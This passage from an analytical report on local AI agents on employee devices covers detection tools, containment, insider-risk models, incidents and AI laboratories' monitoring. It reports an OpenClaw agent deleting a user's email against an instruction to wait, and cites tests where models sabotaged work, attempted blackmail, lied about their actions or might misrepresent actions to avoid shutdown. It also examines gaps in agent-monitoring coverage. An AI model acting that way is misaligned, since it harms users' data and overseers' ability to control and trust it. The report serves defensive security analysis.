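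The opposite problem is that EDR may raise no alert at all. In *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot*, Underhill (2026) reports that Josh McCarthy, an executive at the security company Arms Cyber, says EDR focuses on malicious behavior, not on governing legitimate, signed AI programs. McCarthy concludes that organizations may have little idea which agents are running. That seems too strong for managed devices, where EDR can record an agent's processes even without raising an alert. But someone still has to search those records and decide whether the company has authorized the agents they find.

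Authorisation can go out of date. An employer may have approved the Claude desktop app as a chatbot, or GitHub Copilot as a tool that suggests code, but both products now have agent modes. A list of permitted applications would still allow them because their names and publishers have not changed, so the employer needs control over individual features. Anthropic, for example, documents how administrators can block the Claude Code option that skips permission prompts.

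### Tests of whether tools recognise agents

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how well commercial EDR products recognise local agents. The closest evidence is a November 2026 experiment by Canale and Soulis, who tested their own open-source detector and some simple rules on one Windows workstation.

The experiment used 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, with five repetitions. One rule flagged any script interpreter that had an open internet connection and had started a command shell. Many agents do this, but so does a lot of ordinary automation.

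To show this, Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins". One program contacts a language model and runs commands, while its twin runs the same script but contacts a service that has nothing to do with AI. They describe each program p by its behavior β(p), such as its processes and the timing of its connections, and its identity ι(p), such as the names of the software and of the service it contacts. For an agent a and its twin b:

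β(a) = β(b), but ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector that uses only behavior must classify the agent and its twin the same way, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags the twin. In the experiment, the two behavioral rules flagged every twin.

Canale and Soulis' detector combines both kinds of evidence. It looks for known AI products and services, then checks whether the program that contacts a model also runs commands. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the repetitions. Canale and Soulis acknowledge a limit to the argument about twins. Real agents may differ from ordinary automation in subtler ways, such as the rhythm of a model's replies, and a better behavioral detector might use those differences.

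The detector looks for six kinds of evidence. Claude Code left all six on the test machine, including its installation, settings folders and history. A short home-made agent left only two, its connection to a model and the shell it ran. Software inventories are therefore likely to work much better for commercial products than for agents employees write themselves.

Detection also depends on timing, because the detector is designed to run once an hour. In about one scan in three, it found an agent that was working intermittently. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans over a working day would have about a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)^8) of finding such an agent at least once. Regular use is therefore much easier to find than occasional use. EDR's continuous records could help detect occasional use, but the experiment did not test them.

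The experiment used 12 artificial agents on one computer, so its results can't establish a detection rate for a real company. The people who built the detector also designed the test. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt any product that claims to recognise agents from their behavior alone.

### Advice to keep agents off ordinary workstations

In February 2026, Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and said that it was not appropriate for a standard personal or enterprise workstation. It advised organizations that want to evaluate OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, give the agent its own accounts with few privileges, and limit its access to non-sensitive data. Microsoft also recommended checking the agent's saved instructions for unexpected changes and being ready to rebuild the whole environment.

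Microsoft's precautions would probably have prevented the employee in the earlier example from using her agent to find a customer's contract date, because they would have ruled out access to her Documents folder, the sales database and her Slack account, all of which the agent needed. McKerchar likewise expects even experienced organizations to struggle to make OpenClaw safe while keeping it useful. McKerchar also warns that refusing new tools without offering alternatives often leads staff to ignore the policy, so a ban could increase hidden use on home computers.

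Singapore's guidance, which IMDA published in May 2026, gives more attention to using agents with limits. It also advises against installing OpenClaw on primary work or personal devices that contain sensitive data. By late April, a public database listed over 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, more than 100 of them rated high in severity and more than 10 critical, although developers had already fixed many. IMDA's practical advice includes the following:

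- Use several agents with narrow jobs, such as one for scheduling and one for programming, so that a compromised agent exposes less.
- Require human approval for payments, deleting critical data and messages sent on the organization's behalf, and enforce it with software where possible.
- Keep real passwords away from the agent. A separate service can insert them into approved requests.
- Put the off-switch, network limits and logging where the agent cannot change them.
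- Test the limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden. Someone could tell it to "clean up the folder", for example, and check that it waits for approval before deleting anything.

The fourth recommendation matters most for overstepping. IMDA doesn't consider an agent contained if it can switch off its own logging, and the same reasoning applies to an agent with administrator rights on the laptop where the security software runs.

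Isolating an agent can limit the damage it does, but can also leave the employer with a poorer record of what the agent did. EDR on a laptop may have a limited view of a virtual machine running on it, so the employer needs to monitor the isolated environment as well.

### Containment built into Windows

Operating systems are beginning to offer options between full isolation and full access. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs.

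Microsoft announced two types of container for the preview. Process isolation restricts what a program can reach while it runs in the user's environment. It is fast, so it suits programming agents. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session with its own account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. Windows attributes everything in that session to the agent's account. This would fill one of the most important gaps in EDR records, since an analyst could see whether the person or the agent ran a command.

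MXC became generally available in early October. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the live server's settings, but may not modify those settings. If it tries to change them to finish the job faster, MXC is designed to stop it. The policy stays outside the agent's control, so the agent can't give itself more access.

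The tools for managing this across a company were less complete. In the October announcement, Microsoft said that Entra, its identity service, would "soon" support distinguishing agents from users. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for managing the containers through Intune, Microsoft's MDM product, were also still to come.

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that it was rolling out those Intune policies for supported agents. It also released a public preview of a feature that marks a Windows device as noncompliant if it runs an agent listed as unapproved. The employer's sign-in service can then block the device from corporate resources until the user removes the agent. Burgerhout (2026) notes in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that employers already use the same mechanism to check encryption and operating system versions. Almost all the Intune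 features announced at Ignite were still previews, some of them closed to most customers.

Microsoft can also search for agents by product. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) relays a report from the news site Dark Reading that administrators can find 60 types of local agent on Windows devices, with the number growing to 65. These types include far more than OpenClaw, but Microsoft can't list home-made agents as products.

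Containment mainly addresses overstepping, and only for agents that run inside a container. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent had adopted process isolation by June, and OpenClaw could run its main components in MXC. A container also can't prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. If the policy allows an agent to read the sales database and post to Slack, the agent can post a confidential price to the wrong channel. Microsoft cites research on models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for developing a stronger container based on small virtual machines. That container was still on its roadmap in June.

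### What closer monitoring costs staff

EDR records a lot about employees, including the programs they use, when they use them and often the names of their files. Collecting an agent's conversations also reveals what employees ask it. Someone might ask the same agent to fix a program and to help write a message about an illness or a complaint about a manager. An employer that wants to detect prompt injection has a reason to read prompts, but the same records could be used to judge how hard people work or what they think of the company.

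Uber's safeguards suggest what this kind of collection requires. The company keeps the records for 13 months, removes passwords and keys where it can, and lets only security staff read them. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. These precautions are sensible, but 13 months is a long time to keep a searchable record of what thousands of people asked their assistants.

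Canale and Soulis' detector collects much less. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or file contents, and it masks passwords in the commands it records. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and leaves the agent running. With Microsoft's agent discovery, by contrast, "end users are not notified or affected", according to the deployment guidance that Canale and Soulis quote. Telling staff seems better for trust and for finding out why they wanted the agent, and EU data-protection law generally requires employers to inform people about such monitoring.

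To find hidden use, an employer mostly needs to know which agents are on which devices, and it can learn that without reading anyone's conversations. Investigating an agent that overstepped often requires reading the instruction the agent was given, which is the most private part of the record. One compromise would be to leave conversations on the laptop and have security staff read them only after a specific incident, but the employer would lose some of the early warning that Uber gets.

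Monitoring is hardest to justify on personal devices. EDR on a home computer could record the activity of an employee's partner or children, and MDM could let the employer control settings on a machine it doesn't own. A check like Okta's is less intrusive because it looks for particular software at login, but it still requires the employer's program on the device.

An employer can avoid monitoring home computers by allowing only managed devices to open its sensitive services. The sales database would then refuse a login from the employee's own laptop, whether or not an agent was running. This protects her privacy better than installing EDR on that laptop, but she would need a work laptop for tasks she used to do on her personal one, and she could still give an agent any company documents already saved there.

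## Incident reports and what they change in insider-risk models

When an agent opens the sales database with an employee's login, security software may detect nothing malicious. Employers have long had the same problem with staff, who can do harm with access they legitimately hold, and manage it through insider-risk programmes. Many security companies now want to extend these programmes to agents.

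### The standard model

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a widely used version of the model. Its *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider any person whom an organization has trusted, now or in the past, with access to its resources or with inside knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. The threat is that an insider will use this access or knowledge to harm the organization, whether deliberately or not.

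A malicious insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. A careless one ignores a policy or makes a mistake, such as mistyping an address and emailing a confidential document to a competitor. Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates*, quotes Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust on a third type, the compromised insider, whose credentials or device an attacker has taken over.

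According to CISA, a programme should help an organization "detect, deter, and respond" to these threats. Security staff check access records for activity that doesn't fit a person's job, while managers and human resources staff look for worrying changes in behavior. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer divide the measures into those used before a person is trusted, such as vetting, and those used afterwards, such as continuous monitoring. Both depend on foundations such as governance. Martin and Mercer add that many of these practices have little solid evidence behind them, so the model may not work very well for people either.

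CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the revision covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) also mentions a warning about insiders who expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems, which is relevant to hidden use. But SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide does not cover risk that AI systems themselves create, so it is of little help with overstepping.

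### Where an agent differs from an employee

Martin and Mercer argue that the definition of an insider works for AI if one replaces "person" with "entity". That seems right, but insider-risk programmes also depend on assumptions about how people behave.

One assumption in insider-risk models is that the person an employer vetted in March is still the same person in June. But an OpenClaw agent can keep its name and credentials while its owner switches it to another model, adds skills or edits its memory. Vetting an agent still has some value. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that US agencies test AI models under adversarial conditions before trusting them with sensitive access. But on a laptop, the owner could change the model a minute after the test without telling anyone.

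CISA's definition of insider threat includes unintentional harm, so an agent can fit it without having a motive. But employers lose the early warning they might get with a person, because an agent has no debts or missed promotion for a manager to notice.

It's uncertain whether agents have anything that works like a motive. Pistillo and colleagues list tests in which models sabotaged work, attempted blackmail or lied about their actions, but caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a research exercise about a company called RobotCorp with British guidance on insider risk, and notes that if agents lack motivation, the dangers of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, may never arise.

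Deterrence mostly fails on AI agents. Employees have jobs and reputations to lose, and some forms of misuse could put them in prison. An employer can threaten an agent only with shutdown, and has no good reason to expect that threat to make the agent more careful. The threat could even make things worse. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence alliance countries, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. Sanctions can still influence the agent's owner, who will probably set tighter limits if she knows she will be held responsible for what it does.

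The model also assumes that insiders work at human speed. CISA's revised guide cites research in which organizations took 81 days on average to contain an insider incident. An agent can delete a day's worth of work in minutes, and its speed makes some familiar warning signs less useful. Mika Aalto of the training company Hoxhunt, whom Alger also quotes, says it is hard to tell an employee who downloads 50 files for a weekend presentation from one who is stealing them. An agent working on the same presentation might download all 50 within seconds at three in the morning.

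Finally, investigators usually assume that one person is behind each account. Agents complicate this because EDR often can't separate an agent from its user, and someone else may have instructed the agent. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install updates. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, although that person had no right to delete the logs. The RobotCorp comparison found a similar gap in the exercise, which had not considered an AI that helps a malicious person gain access or influences employees to do harm.

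Access controls hold up best, because a limit on what an account may delete works the same way whether a person or a program is using the account.

### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her main one. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

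Yue sent the agent messages from her phone, such as "do not do that", but it continued until she reached the Mac mini it was running on and ended the run there. PC Gamer (2026) reproduces a reply telling her that the single word "stop" would have worked. Her screenshots show variations on that command but never the word alone. The agent may therefore have had a working stop command that Yue, an AI safety specialist, couldn't find in a hurry.

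Yue blames compaction, in which the runtime replaces part of a conversation with a summary when it becomes too long for the model, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). The main inbox contained far more text than the test one, and the summary may have left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but confirming it would require the agent's logs.

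Published accounts also do not specify which model the agent used, whether Meta managed the Mac mini or whether Yue recovered the emails. They describe the damage differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which cites one news report, says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says it deleted hundreds.

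PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it happened. Yue's account is probably true, since the story was embarrassing for someone in her job and she called it a "rookie mistake". But the coverage is based on her own posts, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

Hosting controls would probably not have helped. People often ask assistants to delete emails, so a provider hosting the model would have had little reason to filter out such a request.

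### The coding tool that installed OpenClaw

Six days earlier, developers who installed an update to the coding agent Cline had also received OpenClaw. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that an unauthorized party had used a stolen credential to publish the update, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, on npm, a public site that distributes software packages. The program itself was identical to the previous version, and Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

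The release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the credential. According to OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities, Cline marked the bad version as deprecated at 11:30 a.m. This stopped the spread, but updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so each user had to remove it separately.

Cline could have prevented the incident. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the underlying weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active.

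Particle's *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, a news aggregator's summary, reports roughly 4,000 downloads and says Microsoft noticed an increase in OpenClaw installations. The number of affected developers may be much smaller, because automated systems also download packages and one person can install the same version several times. It isn't publicly known who published the release, why they chose OpenClaw or how many copies remained afterwards.

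Cline describes the impact as low and says that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and a new copy can do little until someone connects it to a model and accounts. But Microsoft advised that same month against running it on a standard workstation, so an employer could reasonably object to finding it on a developer's laptop.

That employer might also blame the wrong person. A software inventory would list OpenClaw on the laptop, and the employer could easily conclude that the developer had ignored company policy when she might not have known it was there. EDR's record of which process started the installation could clear her, if someone checked it before accusing her.

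### Causes and frequency

The Cline incident was an outside attack that Cline's own mistakes made possible. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the installed copies of OpenClaw did anything wrong.

Yue's case combines user error with overreach by the agent. She only wanted suggestions, but she gave the agent the power to delete email and relied on a written instruction to restrain it. The agent then acted against that instruction. The software was also at fault, because telling an assistant to wait for approval is a normal way to use one.

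Companies tend to blame user error for incidents involving AI agents. Information Age reports that Amazon Web Services blamed human error after its coding assistant Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. That explanation may have been partly fair, since people decide what an agent can access, but Amazon also had an interest in it because it sells Kiro.

These cases can't show how often local agents cause harm. Wang, Tu and colleagues cite a press figure of 220,000 copies of OpenClaw. If that many were in use and Yue's was the only one to delete a large amount of email against instructions, the rate would be 1 in 220,000. If only one such incident in a thousand becomes public, it would be 1 in 220. The published reports give no way to choose between these rates.

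Publicized incidents are also a poor sample. Yue's story spread because of her job, and Cline had to warn the users of a public package. A company whose agent deleted internal files would have no similar reason to disclose it. An employee hiding an agent might not even tell the company's security team, so incidents involving hidden use are probably the most underreported. On the other hand, routine successes, such as an agent sorting an inbox correctly, don't get reported either.

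Surveys could fill some of this gap, but the available figures are too vague. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites research by SailPoint, an identity-security company, in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorized systems and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure the share of agents or tasks involved, and they don't separate agents on laptops from agents on servers. Published accounts of the incident in ITPro's headline also don't establish which machine the agent ran on.

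### New insiders or inherited access

SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) recommends treating agents as insiders, based on an incident in OpenAI's test systems. Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models with access to classified networks and other sensitive government resources "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose.

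In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) takes the opposing view that agents amplify existing risks through the access they receive. Despite its title, SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* similarly describes the threat as "not a new category but a magnified version" of insider risk.

The two sides recommend much the same things, mainly tighter access and closer monitoring. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* quotes a Forbes article that takes a middle position, advising companies to manage an agent like any other privileged user and calling this "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form". The disagreement matters most to an employer that has already restricted its employees' access sensibly, because that employer may not need to do much more if agents only inherit risk.

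Yue's case suggests that it would. The agent inherited Yue's access, so it could delete only what she could delete, but that doesn't explain why the deletion happened. Yue had the same access and left the emails alone, and a human assistant would be unlikely to forget an instruction to wait because the inbox was large. Giving the agent her access made damage more likely, even though it didn't increase the worst possible damage.

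The Cline incident is weaker evidence that AI agents are a new kind of insider. An outsider put an unwanted program on people's computers, and an ordinary remote-control program would have raised much the same concern. The incident is more useful as a warning about inherited privileges, because anyone who later set up that copy of OpenClaw would normally have given it the developer's access.

The inheritance view is better for deciding what an agent should be able to reach, while the insider view is a useful reminder that valid credentials don't guarantee good conduct. "Functionally indistinguishable" is too strong, at least for local agents, because deterrence and the search for personal warning signs work so differently for agents than for people. The insider label can also make an agent sound like an employee who is responsible for its own conduct, when a person chose its permissions and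 could have chosen narrower ones.

### The Five Eyes guidance and unmanaged devices

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is the most detailed official advice on these risks. Agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it together. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

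The guidance takes a fairly narrow view of agents as insiders. It says an attacker can use a compromised agent "as an insider threat", but treats an agent's own unexpected behavior as a separate risk. It also acknowledges that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. CISA co-wrote the guidance, but its own insider-threat guide, revised four months later, still doesn't cover agents as insiders.

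It is written mainly for organizations that build agents or deploy them on purpose, and none of its recommendations is specific to personal or unmanaged devices. Four of its central measures still partly work on such devices because the company's own services can enforce them.

| Measure | What the company can still enforce | What it loses on an unmanaged device |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate agent identities** | Its services can give each registered agent an account and refuse unknown ones | An undeclared agent can use the employee's own login |
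| **Least privilege** | Limits on what each account may read, change or delete | Limits on local files and on the commands the agent runs |
| **Human approval** | Approval steps built into its services | Approval prompts on the computer, which the owner can switch off |
| **Logging** | Its services' own logs | Prompts, commands and local file activity, unless the owner keeps and shares the records |

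Giving agents separate identities helps least when employees use them without the organization's knowledge. The guidance recommends a registry of trusted agents and directs organizations to deny access to any agent not on it. This works when an agent presents its own credentials, but an agent using a browser where the employee is already signed in reaches the service under the employee's identity.

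Least privilege is the most useful of the four because it doesn't require the employer to know that an agent exists. An employee who can't export the whole customer list can't pass that ability on to her agent. It would also have helped Yue, who had asked only for suggestions. Permission to read her email but not delete it would have been enough, and the mail service would have enforced that limit regardless of what happened to her instruction on the Mac mini.

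How well human approval works depends on where the request goes. Under the guidance, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs approval. On an unmanaged computer, an agent that controls the browser might be able to click "approve" itself if the request appears there. A payment system that asks a second employee, or sends the request to a phone the agent can't reach, gives much better protection.

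Service logs remain useful, even if they often don't distinguish the employee from her agent. The guidance recommends denying agents access to their own logs. This is easy on a company's mail server but nearly impossible on a home computer where the agent has its owner's privileges.

An employer that notices suspicious activity in its logs can end the account's sessions and revoke its access tokens. If somebody is watching the logs, this would cut the agent off from company services within minutes. But the employer can't stop the agent's process on a computer it doesn't manage, so the agent could keep working with any company files already saved there.

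## What AI laboratories disclose about agents on staff machines

Researchers and engineers at AI laboratories run agents on work machines much as other developers do. Insider risk is a bigger worry for laboratories than for other employers, because a stolen login could lead to a model that isn't yet public. But unlike most employers, a laboratory hosts the models its staff use, so it can record what an agent sends and receives without installing anything on the laptop.

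### What a laboratory has to contain

A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing a laboratory has. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with the estimated cost of running such a model, which is half a cent or less per thousand tokens. To run a stolen model, a thief would also need to know its architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The laboratory could not recall the stolen copy or monitor its use, so the theft would in effect turn a closed model into an open-weight one.

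A laboratory also has to control access to its unreleased models, since anyone who can send requests to one can use its abilities without having a copy. It has to protect the systems that train and test models, because someone who can change those systems could alter a model or its test results. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds research know-how to the list of things to protect, some of which can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a brief conversation.

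| What the laboratory protects | What a staff laptop can hold | What a staff laptop can reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Small or experimental models; rarely a leading one | Stored copies, if the user's account can read them |
| **Unreleased models** | Keys and sign-ins, and agent programs that call the models | The models themselves, through those programs |
| **Training and test systems** | Code and settings | The systems, if the user may start or change jobs |
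| **Research know-how** | Code, documents, messages and agent transcripts | Shared repositories and chat channels |

A leading model generally needs too much memory to run on a laptop, but storing one is easier. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and some laptops have disks that large. Copying it over a 100-megabit connection would take:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

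Security staff have a good chance of noticing an unexplained transfer that lasts nearly two days. RAND expects the large size of leading models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* says that researchers sometimes still store the weights of closed models on their own hardware. The speaker expects laboratories to increasingly restrict these weights to data centres.

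For the largest models, a laptop matters mainly because it holds credentials and agent programs that call internal models. An agent on the laptop can usually do whatever its user can, such as read a private code repository or start a training job. It also leaves copies of what it reads. If a researcher spends a week developing a new training method with an agent, the transcripts on her disk may explain the method better than any single file in the repository.

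In May 2026, malware spread through a common open-source library and reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories that those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told everyone using its Mac apps to update. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or misused the credentials. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that an AI agent was involved, but an agent running under either employee's account could normally have opened the same repositories.

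### OpenAI's 99.9% figure

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. After an agent finished a session, the monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it gave the session a category and a severity level, and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. These conversations contain much more than EDR normally records, and are similar to what Uber collects from files on its employees' computers.

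OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported.

The 99.9% is the share of coding traffic that the monitor read. It is not a share of employees, laptops or everything OpenAI's models do, and it doesn't measure how much misbehavior the monitor caught. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in ordinary use.

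A small share can still be a lot of sessions. If OpenAI's staff ran ten million in total, the uncovered part could be as large as:

0.1% × 10,000,000 = 10,000 sessions

That is about 67 a day over five months. An engineer who ran 20 sessions every working day would reach about 2,100 in that time, so five such engineers could account for all 10,000. Coverage could therefore be 99.9% even if a few people worked entirely outside the monitoring. If the percentage stays the same, the number of uncovered sessions also grows as total usage grows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes total usage rising rapidly, with researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

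On the other hand, if uncovered sessions triggered alerts at the same rate as monitored ones, they would have added only about one moderate alert in five months (0.1% of 1,000), whatever the total number of sessions. But bespoke setups are probably not typical, because people tend to build them for unusual work and may leave out restrictions that come with the standard tools.

OpenAI could also calculate the share only from traffic it knew about. Let M be the monitored sessions, K the sessions it knew about but didn't monitor, and U the sessions it didn't know about:

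reported coverage = M ÷ (M + K)

true coverage = M ÷ (M + K + U)

With 9,990,000 monitored sessions and 10,000 known but unmonitored ones, reported coverage is 99.9%. If staff ran another 100,000 sessions that nobody knew about, true coverage would be 98.9%, but reported coverage would still be 99.9%.

An agent that calls one of OpenAI's own models is hard to overlook completely, because its requests reach the company's servers. Sessions the company doesn't know about are more likely to come from employees who run open-weight models on their laptops or use personal accounts with other providers. An agent run this way might never access an unreleased model, but it could still read the company's source code.

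### Later figures on coverage

An outside check in the summer produced lower estimates. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two employees could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). Its estimate was roughly 75% to 94% for internal agent traffic that reached the stronger models through the Responses API, an interface for other programs.

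The Codex estimate leaves out 0.8% of traffic, at least eight times the share that OpenAI's March figure left out. This doesn't prove that coverage fell, because "eligible for monitoring" may not mean the same as "monitored", and Codex traffic may not match what OpenAI counted as coding traffic.

The estimate for the Responses API is more relevant to agents that employees write themselves, since these would normally call the model through an interface of this kind. If the API carried ten million sessions, between 600,000 and 2.5 million would be ineligible for monitoring, but many of those could come from programs on servers. The estimate therefore shows that monitoring covered the standard coding tool better than other routes to the same models, but not how much of the gap was on laptops.

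In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. The company then required monitoring of reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, its next model, the requirement covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

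The new design should also make it less important whether an agent runs on a laptop. Its first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token, which is possible only where the model runs. A home-made agent that calls Astra from a laptop should therefore get the same inspection as the standard coding tool. OpenAI's servers can't inspect the agent's activity if it switches to an open-weight model running on the laptop.

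The latest statement is from 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports, citing the company's publication *Managing frontier AI risk*, that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools. If "all" includes local setups, OpenAI has closed the gap it reported in March, at least for agents that use its own models. Rein and Kaufman's exercise can't confirm this because it examined the system only up to 21 July.

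OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to its customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, says the company monitors all external use of the model with tools for signs of misalignment. An agent on an ordinary company's laptop therefore gets some of the same supervision if it uses Astra. This may help with agents overstepping, but the employer learns nothing from it, as with other hosting controls.

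### What security standards ask of staff devices

RAND's report on model weights also proposed five security levels, which laboratories and governments now use as a common scale. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a laboratory could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional attackers making opportunistic attempts with modest resources.
- **SL3:** organised criminal groups and insiders.
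- **SL4:** routine operations by leading state cyber agencies.
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The security levels depend more on expert judgment than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and averaged their opinions on which attackers could carry out which attacks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. The highest level, SL5, is still more of a goal than a checklist, but according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a task force has been working to turn it into a standard that companies could adopt.

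To reduce the risk from laptops, RAND mainly recommends keeping weights off them and storing all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems. At SL3, staff would work through "copy-resistant interfaces", which let them use a model but not read out its weights. RAND considers this practical because most work with a model doesn't require full access to the weights. An agent on a laptop then couldn't copy the model, but it could still use the model for something its owner hadn't authorized.

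Researchers need technical insights to do their jobs, so insights are harder to keep off laptops than model weights. RAND notes that a laboratory can centralise weights, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Its later report therefore sets out five more security levels, specifically for insights. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company controls and limit people's access to what they need to know. The higher levels require increasingly isolated systems and buildings, and substantially restrict normal research. A local agent fits badly with this approach, because its usefulness comes largely from combining material from many places.

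The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires employees to use multi-factor authentication and "managed devices meeting security baselines" once the company has models with High capability, meaning models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. If OpenAI enforces this everywhere, an agent on an employee's home computer should not be able to sign in to internal systems. The framework doesn't specify the baselines, so it is unclear whether they restrict which agents staff may install.

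OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has less detail on devices. It mentions controls for "network, device, and personnel risks" but describes at length only how OpenAI protects its models, with measures such as encryption of weights, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs. It lists sandboxing of models under "Insider threats", next to staff screening and training, so OpenAI seems to accept that its own models belong in an insider-risk programme. But the framework's risk assessments cover released models and only "in some cases" those OpenAI uses internally, so they may not cover some staff agents that run on unreleased models.

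Anthropic has been more specific about software on staff computers. When it activated ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards, in May 2025, it listed a control that lets endpoints run only approved programs. This control could keep OpenClaw off a laptop, but it could not keep out new agent features in programs already approved. Anthropic also listed two-person approval for access to model weights, and it limited how quickly data could leave the systems holding them. Because the weights are large, that limit makes them slow to copy out.

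The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels on RAND's scale for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. The levels set a target for how hard the weights should be to steal, but the framework left the rules for laptops to internal policy. Laboratories revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of how each company approached the problem than of its current rules.

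### Promises and outside checks

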